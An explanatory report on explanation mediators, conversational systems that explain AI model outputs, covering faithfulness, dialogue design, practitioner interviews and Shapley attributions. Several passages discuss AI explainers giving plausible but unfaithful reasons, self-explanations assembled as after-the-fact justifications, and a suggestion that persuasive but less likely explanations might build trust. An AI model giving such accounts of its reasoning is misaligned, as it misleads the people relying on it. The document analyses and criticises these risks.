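# Explanation mediators: explaining AI models to people through conversation

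## What an explanation mediator is

An explanation mediator is a conversational agent that explains an AI model's behaviour to a person by answering their questions about it. Suppose a bank uses a model to score loan applications. A loan officer sees a low score, types "Why did this applicant score so low?", reads the answer and asks about anything still unclear. The program that answers is the mediator, the model that produced the score is the explained model, and the loan officer, who receives the explanation, is the explainee.

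Work on mediators belongs to explainable AI, the field that develops methods for showing people why an AI model gave the output it did. These methods are needed because engineers don't write the rules that a neural network uses to sort, for example, loan applications. Instead, training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the network's outputs fit the examples, and the finished network returns a label or a score without a reason. An engineer can print out all of those numbers and still not know why one applicant scored lower than another. People can understand some simpler models, such as a short list of if-then rules, just by reading them. But Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) point out in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* that opaque models are often more flexible and more accurate, so researchers look for ways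 to explain a model after training.

A missing explanation matters most to people who have to act on a model's output. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, gives the example of fact-checking, where people want to know how a model reached its verdict so they can decide whether and how much to rely on it.

Explainable AI usually produces a static explanation, one that a person sees once and cannot question. A common kind is feature attribution, which scores each part of the input for its contribution to one output. If the input is text, the parts are tokens (words or pieces of words), and the scores often appear as highlighting. If the input is a patient's record, the parts are its entries. *Explanations as Dialogues* (Mathur and Desai, 2026) uses the example of a model that estimates a patient's risk of returning to hospital, with a bar chart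 that gives "prior admissions" a score of +0.78. A nurse cannot learn from the chart whether +0.78 is a lot, or what the risk would be with one fewer admission.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can be wrong about the model without looking wrong to anyone, so researchers distinguish plausibility from faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output.

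Suppose the bank's model turns down an application, and the explanation is "The applicant's income is too low for a loan of this size." The loan officer finds this sensible, but income made almost no difference. The model turned the application down because of the applicant's postcode, where many earlier borrowers had defaulted. The applicant would have got the loan with the same income and a different postcode. The explanation is plausible but unfaithful. The applicant may now spend a year trying to earn more and then be refused again, and the bank does not discover that its lending depends on neighbourhood.

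Jacovi and Goldberg think this combination may be the worst one possible. Their own example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. Reading the explanation more carefully would not help the judge. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. When people rate explanations, they are rating plausibility. Evidence about faithfulness has to come from the model. In the invented case, someone could change the postcode, run the model again and see whether the decision changes.

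Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. An explanation approximates the process it describes, so it always leaves something out, and a determined critic can nearly always find an input on which a method misleads. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to ask how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or group of inputs, and whether that is enough for the intended use. Sun adds utility as a criterion, meaning whether an explanation helps people do what they set out to do. An explanation can be faithful and easy to believe without making the loan officer any better at spotting bad decisions.

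### The 2022 proposal

The name "mediator" comes from *Mediators*, a position paper by Feldhus, Ravichandran and Möller (2022), three researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence and the Technical University of Berlin. They published it in July 2022 at a workshop on explainable AI, part of the IJCAI-ECAI conference in Vienna. The paper argues for a line of research and reports no experiment. Others had already made the case for treating explanation as a conversation, but Feldhus and colleagues found no account of how to do it for models that process language. They set out what a mediator would need, drew up a blueprint for one but did not build it, and compared the blueprint with existing research.

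Their worked example uses a model for sentiment analysis, which sorts texts as positive or negative. The model classifies a line from a dataset of film reviews, "the year 's best and most unpredictable comedy", as positive. (The stray space comes from the dataset splitting sentences into tokens.) Feldhus and colleagues admit that sentiment analysis is a trivial task to explain, but they chose it because few explanation methods existed for harder tasks.

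A diagram at the start of the paper connects the explainee, the model and the mediator in six steps. These are the steps for the film review.

1. The explainee gives the model an input, the line about the comedy.
2. The model returns its prediction, "positive".
3. The mediator generates explanations of that prediction. It might, for instance, compute a feature attribution in which *best* and *unpredictable* receive the highest scores.
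4. The mediator holds a dialogue with the explainee, beginning perhaps with the statement that these two words were the most important.
5. The explainee acts on the explanation and asks a follow-up question, such as what would break the prediction. The mediator answers that changing *best* to *finest* turns it negative. Steps 4 and 5 repeat until the explainee is satisfied.
6. The dialogue serves as corrective feedback, from which the model can improve.

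The paper offers these answers only as samples, but they illustrate how a second question can change the explainee's understanding. After the first answer, where a static explanation would have ended, the explainee might well suppose that the model responds to praise. The second answer makes that hard to believe, since *finest* is praise as high as *best*.

The mediator plays no part in steps 1 and 2. The prediction is complete before any explaining starts, so the mediator can be separate software, written by different people and at a different time from the model. Step 6 goes beyond explanation because it lets the explainee's reactions change the model. Feldhus and colleagues are cautious about this step because retraining is expensive and an explainee with mistaken ideas could make the model worse.

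To run this loop a mediator has four tasks, and the paper gives each its own section.

Feldhus and colleagues want the mediator's explanations to be "atomic", with only a few ideas in each, so that the explainee can take one in before asking for the next.

An explanation mediator has to answer in words. An attribution method returns scores for tokens, and the mediator must turn them into a sentence such as "*best* and *unpredictable* are most important" and decide how much else to mention.

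An explanation mediator has to understand questions, which mostly means working out what type of explanation a question calls for. "Which words mattered most?" calls for a feature attribution. "What if the sentence was in the passive voice?" is harder, because the mediator must rewrite the sentence correctly and then run the model on the new version.

The mediator also has to keep track of the conversation, including what the explainee already knows. Without a record of earlier turns, it can't answer a question like "And what about the other word?"

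Feldhus and colleagues picture these tasks as separate modules of one system. They cover only text, but they expect the same structure to suit other kinds of model. They also allow that a single system could instead be trained to select, generate and deliver explanations all at once.

Two years later, progress on the tasks was uneven. Feldhus (2024) named TalkToModel, ConvXAI, InterroLang and LLMCheckup as representative systems and noted that each has a language understanding component, an explanation algorithm, a response generation component and a graphical interface. The first three components match three of the mediator's tasks, but the list has an interface in place of the blueprint's conversation tracking. Feldhus judged that, as a result, the systems take no account of context and often only answer users' requests for explanations.

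### Tool-running mediators and self-explaining models

Conversational explanations come from two quite different designs, and the difference decides how much an explainee can conclude from an answer.

A tool-running mediator is separate from the model it explains. It receives a question, runs an analysis on the model, and reports the result. Feldhus and colleagues planned for this design, with a pool of explanation methods that the mediator draws from as the conversation requires.

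TalkToModel, built by Slack and colleagues, is an early working example. It explains models that make predictions from tables of data. A language model translates the user's question into commands in a small programming language, a second component executes the commands, and the results go into the reply. In one sample conversation about a diabetes model, a user asks what the model predicts for patients older than 30, and what it would predict if their body mass index were 10 points higher. The system replies that the model predicts diabetes for 53.2% of these patients as they are, and for 69.9% with the change. Both figures come from running the diabetes model, once on the original records and once on the altered ones.

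Recent systems still use this design. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) built a mediator for a small neural network that scores applications for a higher credit card limit. A large language model interprets the user's question and picks from a fixed set of explanation methods, and ordinary code runs the chosen method on the network. Xuan and colleagues kept the language model away from the explanatory values to reduce the risk of fabricated explanations. *Explainability Assistant* (2026) extends TalkToModel with newer language models and applies it to predictions of energy consumption.

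So a tool-running mediator may well contain a language model. It counts as tool-running because the substance of its answers comes from an analysis of the explained model. Its answers can still be unfaithful. The analysis method may be a poor approximation, and the language model may misstate the results. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Plausible to Actionable* that language models, when they put the output of explanation methods into prose, can over-interpret it, leave parts out or invent causal claims. But a developer can look for each of these faults by rerunning the analysis and comparing the mediator's wording with the numbers.

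A self-explaining model has no separate mediator. The same language model gives the answer and, when the user asks why, writes an account of how it reached that answer, which researchers call a self-explanation. If a user asks a chatbot whether the line about the comedy is positive, and then asks for the reason, the chatbot might reply, "Unpredictable comedies are funny." The 2022 paper uses that sentence as an example of a free-text explanation generated by a model. Feldhus and colleagues included generated explanations as one method, alongside others that stay closer to the model's workings. They warned that people might trust generated explanations too much if given nothing else, because developers usually train the models that write them to match explanations that people find acceptable.

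Chatbots have since made self-explaining models the norm. Mathur and Desai observe that conversation is becoming the main way many people encounter AI systems, and so also the main way those systems explain themselves. In one of their scenarios, a man named David plans a weekend trip with a travel assistant and asks why it recommended a certain destination. The assistant replies that it put family-friendly parks ahead of cities because he had mentioned a child and a liking for the outdoors. David is satisfied, but he cannot tell from the reply whether his remarks shaped the recommendation or the assistant assembled them into a justification afterwards, and nobody has run an analysis that a developer could repeat.

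Herrewijnen and colleagues describe self-explanations as highly plausible and questionably faithful. One reason they give for doubting the faithfulness is that a language model writes its explanation by the same process that produced its answer, with no access to information about how that answer came about. Self-explanations still carry some information about the models that write them. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) had other models predict a language model's output with and without its self-explanations. The explanations improved the predictions for every language model in the main experiment, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, but even for the best of them corrected only about a third of the wrong predictions.

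One system can also combine the two designs. LLMCheckup, from Feldhus's list, examines large language models using both interpretability tools and the models' own explanations, which is close to the pool of methods described in the 2022 paper.

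## Why explain through dialogue, and what a mediator must then do

The case for explaining models through conversation predates the term "mediator". Miller (2017) makes it most fully in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review that draws on more than 250 publications by philosophers, psychologists and cognitive scientists. Miller complained that most researchers in explainable AI relied on their own intuition about what makes a good explanation, although other fields had studied the question for decades.

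The argument for dialogue has three premises. People explain things to one another by answering particular questions in conversation, and they expect the same of a machine. People can take in only a little at a time. No single explanation method covers everything they might want to know. If all this is true, a person facing a model's output needs to ask a question, get a short answer and ask again.

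### How people explain things to each other

When people ask why something happened, they usually want to know why it happened rather than something else they had in mind. Philosophers call what happened the fact and the alternative the foil. People often leave the foil unstated, but what counts as a good answer depends on it. Miller gives the example of a woman called Elizabeth who opens a door because she feels hot. Her feeling hot is a good explanation for someone who wondered why she didn't leave the door shut, but not for someone who wondered why she didn't turn on the air conditioning, because feeling hot would explain turning it on equally well.

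The right explanation of an AI model's output also depends on the foil, the alternative the explainee had in mind. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, imagine an image recognition system that labels a photograph as an indigo bunting, a small blue bird. Pointing to the colour blue helps someone who wondered why the system didn't say "chickadee", but someone who wondered why it didn't say "pair of jeans" needs to hear about the wings and beak. A static explanation is based on a guess about the foil, whereas in a conversation the explainee can name it.

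Knowing the foil also makes explaining easier. Miller uses an imaginary system that sorts pictures of arthropods into spiders, beetles, bees and flies. An explanation of why a picture shows a spider rather than a beetle only has to mention that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. It can leave out the eyes, wings and stinger, whereas a full explanation would have to include everything that played a part.

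*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites experimental evidence that people prefer contrastive explanations for psychological reasons, not merely because complete causal explanations are long. It also cites findings that software users ask for explanations mostly when something looks abnormal or inappropriate. In those cases there is nearly always a foil, which is what the user expected. A loan officer surprised by a low score, for example, wants to know why it wasn't higher. But Miller also reports a dissenting view that some why-questions come from curiosity and have no foil. A new employee who wonders how the scoring works may want the whole chain of causes.

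People also pick one or two causes out of many and call those the explanation. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded, a faulty seal seemed a better explanation than the oxygen in the atmosphere. The oxygen was certainly a cause and the seal only a likely one, but everyone already knew about the oxygen.

People cite different causes to different listeners. In an experiment that Miller describes, participants read a police report about George, who had been charged with assault after a school fight. The report covered both George and the circumstances of the fight. The participants then explained the assault to another person. Some believed that this person already knew about George, others that the person knew about the circumstances, and others that the person knew about neither. Each group explained the assault differently, choosing an unusual factor that they thought the listener had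 not heard about.

This fits a theory by the psychologist Denis Hilton, which Miller adopts. Hilton divides explaining into two stages. First the explainer works out what caused the event. Then the explainer tells someone else, and that second stage is a conversation, with a conversation's rules. For the rules Hilton turned to the philosopher Paul Grice, who described what speakers expect of each other when they cooperate. Grice's four maxims apply to the bank's mediator from the previous section like this:

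- Quality: say only what you believe and have evidence for. The mediator should not name income as the reason unless an analysis of the model supports it.
- Quantity: say as much as the listener needs and no more. If two entries in the application account for nearly all of the low score, the mediator should not list forty.
- Relation: be relevant. If the loan officer asks why this applicant scored lower than the last one, the mediator should stick to what differs between them.
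- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly. "Debt is high relative to income" is better than the name of a column in the bank's database.

Breaking the maxim of quantity by adding irrelevant facts wastes the listener's time and can also distort their judgment. Miller describes a study by Tetlock and Boettger in which participants predicted the grades of a student called David, having learned that he studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Some also received irrelevant facts about him, which diluted the effect of the relevant one: they predicted better grades for the David who studied 3 hours and worse grades for the one who studied 31. The effect disappeared in a later experiment when participants were told that the facts had been picked at random. Apparently, people had assumed they were given the facts for a reason. An explainee who reads a chart with forty bars may likewise assume that every bar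 is there for a reason.

Finally, listeners dispute explanations, and a static explanation cannot respond. Research on everyday explanations found that most statements in them defend a claim, such as the claim that a supposed cause was present. Miller therefore asks what a system should do when the listener does not accept its explanation.

### Limited attention and a choice of methods

The second premise is that people can absorb only so much of an explanation. Feldhus and colleagues use the term "cognitive chunks" for the separate ideas a reader must hold in mind to follow one. Designers are tempted to include as many as possible so that the explanation is sufficient, meaning that it contains enough to justify the model's output. The result can be hard to understand and of little use. Mathur and Desai give an invented but realistic example. Margaret, who is 72, uses a medication management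 app that tells her to raise something with her doctor. When she asks why, the reply lists fatigue on 5 of the last 7 days, an average blood pressure of 142/91 over 14 days and a medication adherence score of 61%, each with a note on the threshold. The reply is accurate, but Margaret reads it twice, puts her phone down and does not mention it at her next appointment.

Feldhus and colleagues would give the user one point at a time and let her ask for the next. They argue that the conversation as a whole can be a sufficient explanation even though each reply is short.

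Some evidence suggests that short, partial explanations need this support. In an experiment that Miller reports, Kulesza and colleagues gave people song recommendations with explanations that varied in soundness (whether they were correct) and completeness (whether they named all the underlying causes). People who saw explanations that were both sound and complete understood the recommender best, but those explanations took the most effort relative to their benefit. The sound but incomplete explanations were the least popular and led to more requests for clarification. The experiment did not test dialogue, but a dialogue can answer such requests.

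Weld and Bansal favor dialogue for a different reason. Any explanation of a complex model leaves things out, so people need some way to trust that nothing important is missing. Weld and Bansal propose letting them ask for more detail until they are satisfied.

The third premise is that drilling down usually takes more than one method. In *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, Sokol and Flach (2020) argue that no explanation method meets every need, because engineers, operators and the people a decision affects want different things. A feature attribution shows which parts of an application mattered, but it doesn't show the applicant what to change. A counterfactual explanation names a change that would alter the decision, but it may leave out other entries that counted heavily. Feldhus and colleagues suggest using the methods in sequence, with an attribution early on to help the explainee form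 a guess about how the model works, and then a counterfactual explanation to test that guess.

Sokol and Flach warn that, under this plan, methods built separately can contradict one another about the same output, and they found no account of how a system should resolve such conflicts. They avoided the problem in their first system by using a decision tree, a model simple enough to supply several kinds of explanation directly from its structure. They also distinguish an interactive system from an interactive explanation. A program that lets users choose among five fixed charts is interactive, but its explanations are not, because users can't change the charts. In their system, users could adjust the explanation itself, for example by ruling out counterfactuals that change a certain feature. A loan applicant can't act on "You would have got the loan if you were ten years younger", and should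 be able to ask for an explanation that leaves age alone.

### Is human practice a good guide for machines?

Much of this argument rests on an inference from how people explain to how machines should explain, which needs defending. Miller defends it on the grounds that people treat artificial agents somewhat like other people and will expect familiar kinds of explanation from them.

That is a reasonable claim about listeners. The explainee is human whether a person or a machine is explaining, so they still have limited attention and a habit of asking with a foil in mind. However, the experiments behind the claim dealt with fights, illnesses and students, and it is an assumption that people reason about a neural network's outputs in the same way. It is less clear that a machine should copy human speakers. *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (2021) points out that people readily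 explain wrong answers and that human explanations are always incomplete. It concludes that researchers should be sceptical about using them as a standard of truth for machine explanations.

People are also biased in how they judge explanations. In experiments by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, participants explaining a patient's symptoms tended to choose a single disease over a combination of several, even when the figures they received made the combination more likely. The tendency weakened when Lombrozo told them outright how probable the combination was. Another study, which Weld and Bansal cite, found that merely giving people an explanation for a claim makes them think the claim is more likely to be true. Weld and Bansal ask whether an explanation system should exploit such limitations or protect people from them.

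Miller does not entirely rule out the first. He notes that the explainer may want to create trust while the explainee wants to understand, and allows that a less likely but more convincing explanation might sometimes be better if it gets people to act positively. This is the weakest part of the case for imitating people, because it would let the bank's mediator tell an applicant about income when the model had decided on the postcode. *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* (2022) observes that people always explain with some outcome in mind, although they tacitly expect a machine's explanation to be neutral. That expectation would make it harder for an explainee to notice when a mediator was trying to persuade them.

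Hilton's two stages help to show which parts of human explanation a mediator should copy. The findings about contrast, selection and the maxims mostly concern the second stage, telling someone the explanation. They are good guidance for how a mediator should present the causes of an output, but they don't justify misstating those causes, which Grice's maxim of quality forbids. Miller also treats truth as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation.

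### Would a dashboard do as well?

Even if people need to ask follow-up questions, they may not need to ask them in words. The obvious alternative to conversation is an explanation dashboard, a screen of charts and controls from which the user picks explanations. A loan officer could click on a bar to see more detail, or drag a slider to see how a higher income would change the score.

Miller concedes that the theories of explanation he relies on do not depend on language. He writes that a person could ask a question by interacting with a visual object and receive a picture as the answer, and Grice's maxims would apply to the picture. So the research on human explanation supports interaction, but the case for natural language needs a different argument.

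Dialogue is easier to start using than a dashboard, where users have to know which chart answers their question. Someone who wonders "Would she have got the loan with a steadier job?" has to realise that the what-if panel can answer this and then find the right control. With a mediator, the user can just type the question. This advantage should be greatest for people with no training in machine learning, and smaller for an analyst who uses the same dashboard every day.

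Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, favour conversation but list several drawbacks. A region of an image is easier to point to than to describe, and uncertainty is easier to convey in a plot than in a sentence. Because a conversation is linear, an expert following several lines of inquiry will struggle to return to an earlier one. People also phrase questions vaguely, which forces the system to guess or ask for clarification. For most of these problems, Lakkaraju and colleagues propose adding visual elements, such as plots in the replies or the option of clicking on part of an image. Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, offered five people the same explanation methods through a chat and a dashboard, and the participants saw strengths in both.

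### What 26 practitioners asked for

Lakkaraju and colleagues also asked 26 people who use explanations at work what they wanted, in semi-structured interviews of 30 minutes. Fourteen were medical doctors who also do research and used explanation methods to understand models that diagnose diseases ranging from diabetes to rare cancers. The other 12 were policy researchers working with models of financial decisions such as loan approvals. Sixteen of the 26 had more than a year's experience with explanation tools, and the rest had about six months to a year.

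All 26 had used LIME and SHAP, two popular feature attribution methods. Eleven said they understood the technical details of LIME, but none understood the workings of any other method. They used the methods in much the same way, looking at the five to eight features with the highest scores for a given prediction, and 21 also checked whether certain features had pushed the prediction up or down.

All 26 liked gaining some understanding of deep learning models from these tools, and 21 liked seeing which features counted for and against an output. Their complaints were mostly about what happened after they received an explanation. Twenty-five disliked being unable to hold a conversation with the explanation, 24 being unable to follow up, and 23 being unable to ask their own questions. Twenty-four disliked not knowing how accurate an explanation was. "I don't know anything about how correct the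 explanation is!" said one, who worried about both relying on a wrong explanation and ignoring a right one. Twenty-one disliked how poorly the tools explained groups of cases, such as all patients over 65, and 24 said it was important to improve this.

When the interviewers asked what features explanations should have, 24 of the 26 participants brought up some form of interactive dialogue unprompted. The interviewers suggested it to the other two, and in the end 25 of the 26 wanted it. The interviewers then asked those 25 what such a system should be able to do, though Lakkaraju and colleagues report the answers as counts out of 26.

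| The system should | Practitioners who agreed |
|---|---|
| remove the need to learn and write commands | 24 |
| state the accuracy of its explanations | 24 |
| preserve context and allow follow-up questions | 23 |
| respond in real time | 21 |
| decide which explanation method to run | 17 |

Many respondents compared the system they imagined to a colleague, whom they could ask for the reason behind a diagnosis or a risk assessment. People don't tell a colleague which algorithm to explain with, so it is a little surprising that nine of the 26 did not ask for the system to make that choice (last row). Perhaps some of these experienced users wanted to choose the algorithm themselves, but this isn't clear from the interviews.

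These numbers are good evidence of what frustrates practitioners about current tools, which they had used for months or years, but much weaker evidence that dialogue would help. The respondents had not tried such a system, and people are often wrong about what will help them. None of the questions that Lakkaraju and colleagues list offered an interactive dashboard as an alternative, so respondents who were tired of one-off charts had little choice but to favor conversation. The sample was also small and included only people who already worked with explanations, which leaves out patients and loan applicants. Finally, wanting a conversation doesn't show that having one would improve people's understanding of a model or their decisions, which only experiments can measure.

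From the interviews and their own views, Lakkaraju and colleagues drew five principles for interactive explanations:

1. Interact appropriately. The system understands a continuing series of requests and matches each with a suitable explanation.
2. Respond appropriately. Its replies are informative, satisfying and set in context.
3. Calibrate the responses. Each explanation comes with a reliable indication of how confident the user can be in it.
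4. Reduce the overhead. Users should need little or no code, and the system must make understanding a model strictly easier than it was.
5. Consider context. The system interprets each input in the light of earlier questions, replies and data.

Lakkaraju and colleagues argue that natural language dialogue satisfies all five principles, but it would be more accurate to say that dialogue allows for all five. A mediator can easily say "I'm highly confident in this explanation", but the third principle requires a basis for that confidence. Dialogue doesn't solve three problems they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper: there are few measures of an explanation's quality, running a method twice can produce two different results, and a slight change to the input can change the explanation a lot.

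The principles also don't plainly require an explanation to be faithful to the model. The second requires satisfying explanations and the third requires honest confidence, but a plausible, unfaithful explanation could still meet the second.

### Eight requirements for a mediator

Feldhus and colleagues fill that gap by asking for faithful methods among those the mediator can use. They also add requirements that did not come from the interviews. Their paper and the one by Lakkaraju and colleagues together yield eight requirements, though neither paper groups them as this report does.

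1. Faithful. The reasons that the mediator gives are the ones that led the explained model to its output, or close enough to them for the purpose.
2. Intelligible. The explainee can follow the explanation without training in machine learning. Feldhus and colleagues cite the view that people understand narratives better than numbers and probabilities, which is one reason to answer in sentences.
3. Brief. Each reply contains few ideas and closes as many gaps in the explainee's knowledge as it can with them.
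4. Responsive to free questions. Explainees ask what they like in their own words, and the mediator finds the method that can answer.
5. Aware of context and of the person's knowledge. It remembers what the two have already discussed. Feldhus and colleagues go further than the principle on context and want it to estimate what the explainee knows and expects, so that it can choose what to say as the participants in the experiment about George did.
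6. Open about its own accuracy. It tells the explainee how far to rely on an explanation, which 24 of the 26 practitioners wanted.
7. Able to correct misunderstandings and take feedback. If the explainee draws a wrong conclusion, the mediator notices and puts it right. If the explainee objects, it can respond. Feldhus and colleagues cite a study in which the option of giving feedback made users less frustrated.
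8. Fast and free of code. Replies come quickly enough for a conversation, and nobody has to write commands to get them.

These requirements have different kinds of support. The fourth, fifth, sixth and eighth address complaints from people who use explanations at work, although these practitioners asked the system to remember the conversation, not to model what they know. The case for brevity comes from research on attention and conversation. The case for correcting misunderstandings rests mainly on theory, and no practitioner is counted as asking for it. Faithfulness needs no survey to support it, because an explanation that misdescribes the model fails at its only purpose.

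### Where the requirements conflict

A designer cannot simply work down this list, because meeting one requirement often makes another harder to meet.

The deepest conflict is between making an explanation faithful to the model and making it intelligible. A neural network may combine thousands of factors, too many to describe in a sentence a loan officer can follow. The conflict can arise even when a model is simple, because people more readily accept explanations that fit what they already believe, and the model's real reasons may not. Weld and Bansal describe a model that predicted whether patients with pneumonia would die. It was simple enough for its designers to plot the effect of each feature, and the plots showed that a history of asthma lowered the predicted risk, which would look absurd to a doctor. The likely cause was that asthma patients in the data had received prompt and aggressive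 treatment, which was not among the model's inputs. The model scored well on test data, but it could have badly underestimated the danger to an asthma patient who had not had such treatment. A mediator that gave only explanations doctors find sensible might have left out the effect of asthma, which was the most important thing to tell them.

Being brief conflicts with being complete. Dialogue is supposed to resolve this by spreading the explanation over several turns, but that works only if the explainee keeps asking. Feldhus and colleagues have the conversation go on until the explainee is satisfied, but satisfaction is a poor sign that the explanation is complete. In their film review example, someone content with the first answer would never hear about *finest*. People are more likely to stop early when the first answer is simple and agreeable. The mediator could volunteer the second fact,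 but the reply would be longer. Miller also sees a limit to volunteering, because people need fewer explanations as they get used to a system, and one that explains every decision unasked becomes a distraction.

Being open about an explanation's accuracy makes it harder to keep the answer short and clear. Suppose the mediator says debt lowered the score, then adds that the method is an approximation, that a second run put employment first, and that the result holds only for similar applicants. Each caveat is true and helps the loan officer judge how far to rely on the answer, but together they may obscure it. Leaving them out is worse, because simply receiving an explanation tends to raise people's confidence. One possible compromise is to give a short verbal grade of the explanation's accuracy, with details available on request, provided the grade is based on a measurement.

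Adapting an explanation to the explainee can make it less faithful. A mediator can safely tell a doctor and a patient different parts of the truth, or leave out what someone already knows. But a mediator that adapts to people's expectations can also tell them what they expect to hear instead of the truth. Mathur and Desai warn that a fluent answer that fits earlier remarks, like the one David got from his travel assistant, may encourage too much trust. A developer can guard against this by using information about the explainee only to choose which results the mediator reports and how it words them, never to change the results.

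LIME and SHAP can be slow because they run the explained model many times on altered inputs. Lakkaraju and colleagues note that the number of altered inputs can change the explanation considerably, so using fewer speeds up the reply but may make it less dependable. They suggest preparing explanations in the background during the conversation, but this helps only with questions the system can foresee.

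Free questions are hard to foresee, which also makes it hard to decide how to word the replies. A language model that writes each reply from scratch can respond to almost anything, but it may say something false. Scripted replies are safer, but somebody has to write them for every type of explanation, and they become stiff in a long conversation. Lakkaraju and colleagues expect designers to choose something in between.

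Answering freely can also give away too much. Sokol and Flach point out that someone who can ask unlimited what-if questions can learn from the answers how a model behaves, and then copy it, game it or extract private training data. A loan applicant can fairly ask which change would get the application approved, but someone planning a fraudulent application can ask the same question. The bank could limit the number or detail of its answers, but honest applicants would then learn less about why it turned them down.

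## Choosing an explanation and putting it into words

A mediator can report only what its explanation methods reveal about the model. For text classifiers, Feldhus and colleagues proposed a pool of five types of explanation, taken from *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021), a survey of methods for explaining a model after training. Each type answers a different question about an example film review, "the year 's best and most unpredictable comedy", which the model classifies as positive.

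| Type | Question | Sample answer |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Which tokens mattered most? | *best* and *unpredictable* |
| Adversarial example | What would break the prediction? | Changing *best* to *finest* makes it negative |
| Influential example | Which training examples influenced it? | "a delightfully unpredictable, hilarious comedy", also positive |
| Counterfactual | What would a valid opposite look like? | *best* becomes *worst*, *unpredictable* becomes *predictable* |
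| Generated rationale | How would an explanation in plain language read? | "Unpredictable comedies are funny" |

Every type of explanation has an explanation scope, the set of questions it can validly answer. A correct explanation becomes misleading when a mediator uses it to answer a question outside that scope.

### Dividing the credit

Feature attribution divides the credit for one output among the parts of the input. The best-known way of doing this comes from game theory. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, introduce it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. To find out what one employee contributes, add that person to every possible group of colleagues, note how much the profit rises each time, and take a weighted average. The result is the employee's Shapley value. Lundberg and Lee (2017),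 in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on the same calculation, with features in place of employees and the model's score in place of profit:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$F$ is the set of all features, $S$ is any group of features without $i$, $|S|$ is the number of features in that group, and $v(S)$ is the model's score when only the features in $S$ are present. The bracket is the amount feature $i$ adds to the score when it joins the group, and the fraction is the group's weight in the average.

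Take just two features of the review, *best* and *unpredictable*, and suppose that a score above 0.50 counts as positive. With invented numbers, the model's score for the positive class is 0.50 with neither word, 0.80 with *best* alone, 0.60 with *unpredictable* alone and 0.95 with both. Each word can join either an empty group or the other word, and both cases have a weight of one half:

$$\phi_{\text{best}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.80-0.50) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.95-0.60) = 0.325$$

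$$\phi_{\text{unpredictable}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.60-0.50) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.95-0.80) = 0.125$$

The two attributions sum to 0.45, the difference between the score with neither word and the score with both. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They showed that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with this property and two others: a missing feature gets no credit, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature has a larger effect.

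An explainee can see from the attributions how much each word added to the score, but not which word to remove to change the verdict. *Best* has by far the higher attribution, yet deleting it leaves a score of 0.60, which is still positive. Similarly, a loan officer who hears that debt was the most important factor cannot conclude that less debt would have got the applicant the loan.

The gap also appears in real data. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, took the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest in three datasets about income and credit. They then used a program to search for changes to just one of those features that would alter the model's output. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, changing any one of the top three alone worked less than half the time, and often less than 30% of the time.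 Changing the remaining features together almost always worked. The comparison is uneven because 17 features offer more ways to alter an output than one, but the low figures for the top features are informative even without it. The exception was a dataset of loans in which the lender's own grade for each loan dominated the predictions. There, the program could nearly always find a change to LIME's top feature that altered the output.

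Computing $v(S)$ also requires choosing stand-in values for the missing features, because a model that expects forty entries on a loan application cannot run on two. Chen and colleagues show that different stand-ins can produce different explanations of the same model. In their example, a model makes a prediction about a man from his height, weight and gender, and the stand-in for every missing feature is zero. Being male gets an attribution of 0 if men are coded as 0 in the data and −10 if they are coded as 1, even though the two versions of the model make identical predictions.

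Averages over the data are less arbitrary than zeros, but the result depends on which applicants the program draws its stand-ins from. Chen and colleagues point out that if these applicants resemble the present one in the features the program has kept, credit spreads over correlated features, including ones the model does not use. At a bank whose model uses only postcodes, income would receive some of the credit because richer people tend to live in certain postcodes. Drawing stand-ins from all applicants avoids this, but may create combinations of entries that no real applicant has.

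Exact calculation is rarely practical. The review's eight tokens form 256 possible groups, but 20 features form more than a million, so SHAP usually estimates the values from a sample. LIME instead fits a simple linear model to altered versions of the input and uses that model's weights as the attributions. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) shows that when the explained model is a language model whose output varies from run to run, some of the guarantees behind Shapley values hold only for certain ways of calculating the values.

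### Changing the input until the output changes

Adversarial examples and counterfactuals are both altered inputs that change a model's output. Madsen and colleagues distinguish them by whether the correct answer changes too. A positive review altered to call a film the year's *finest* comedy is still positive, so a model that now labels it negative is wrong, and the altered review is an adversarial example. If the altered review instead calls the film the year's *worst* and most *predictable* comedy, it really is negative, so a model that changes its label is right, and the review is a counterfactual.

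HotFlip finds adversarial examples using the model's gradients, which measure how steeply its error would rise if a given token changed. It uses them to estimate which replacement would increase the error most, without running the model on every possible one. For whole words, it allows only replacements close in meaning to the original. In an invented example by Madsen and colleagues, swapping in *finest* reduces the probability of "positive" from 0.91 to 0.30, and also replacing *unpredictable* with *unforeseeable* reduces it to 0.08. Another method has a language model paraphrase the whole sentence and keeps the closest paraphrase that changes the prediction.

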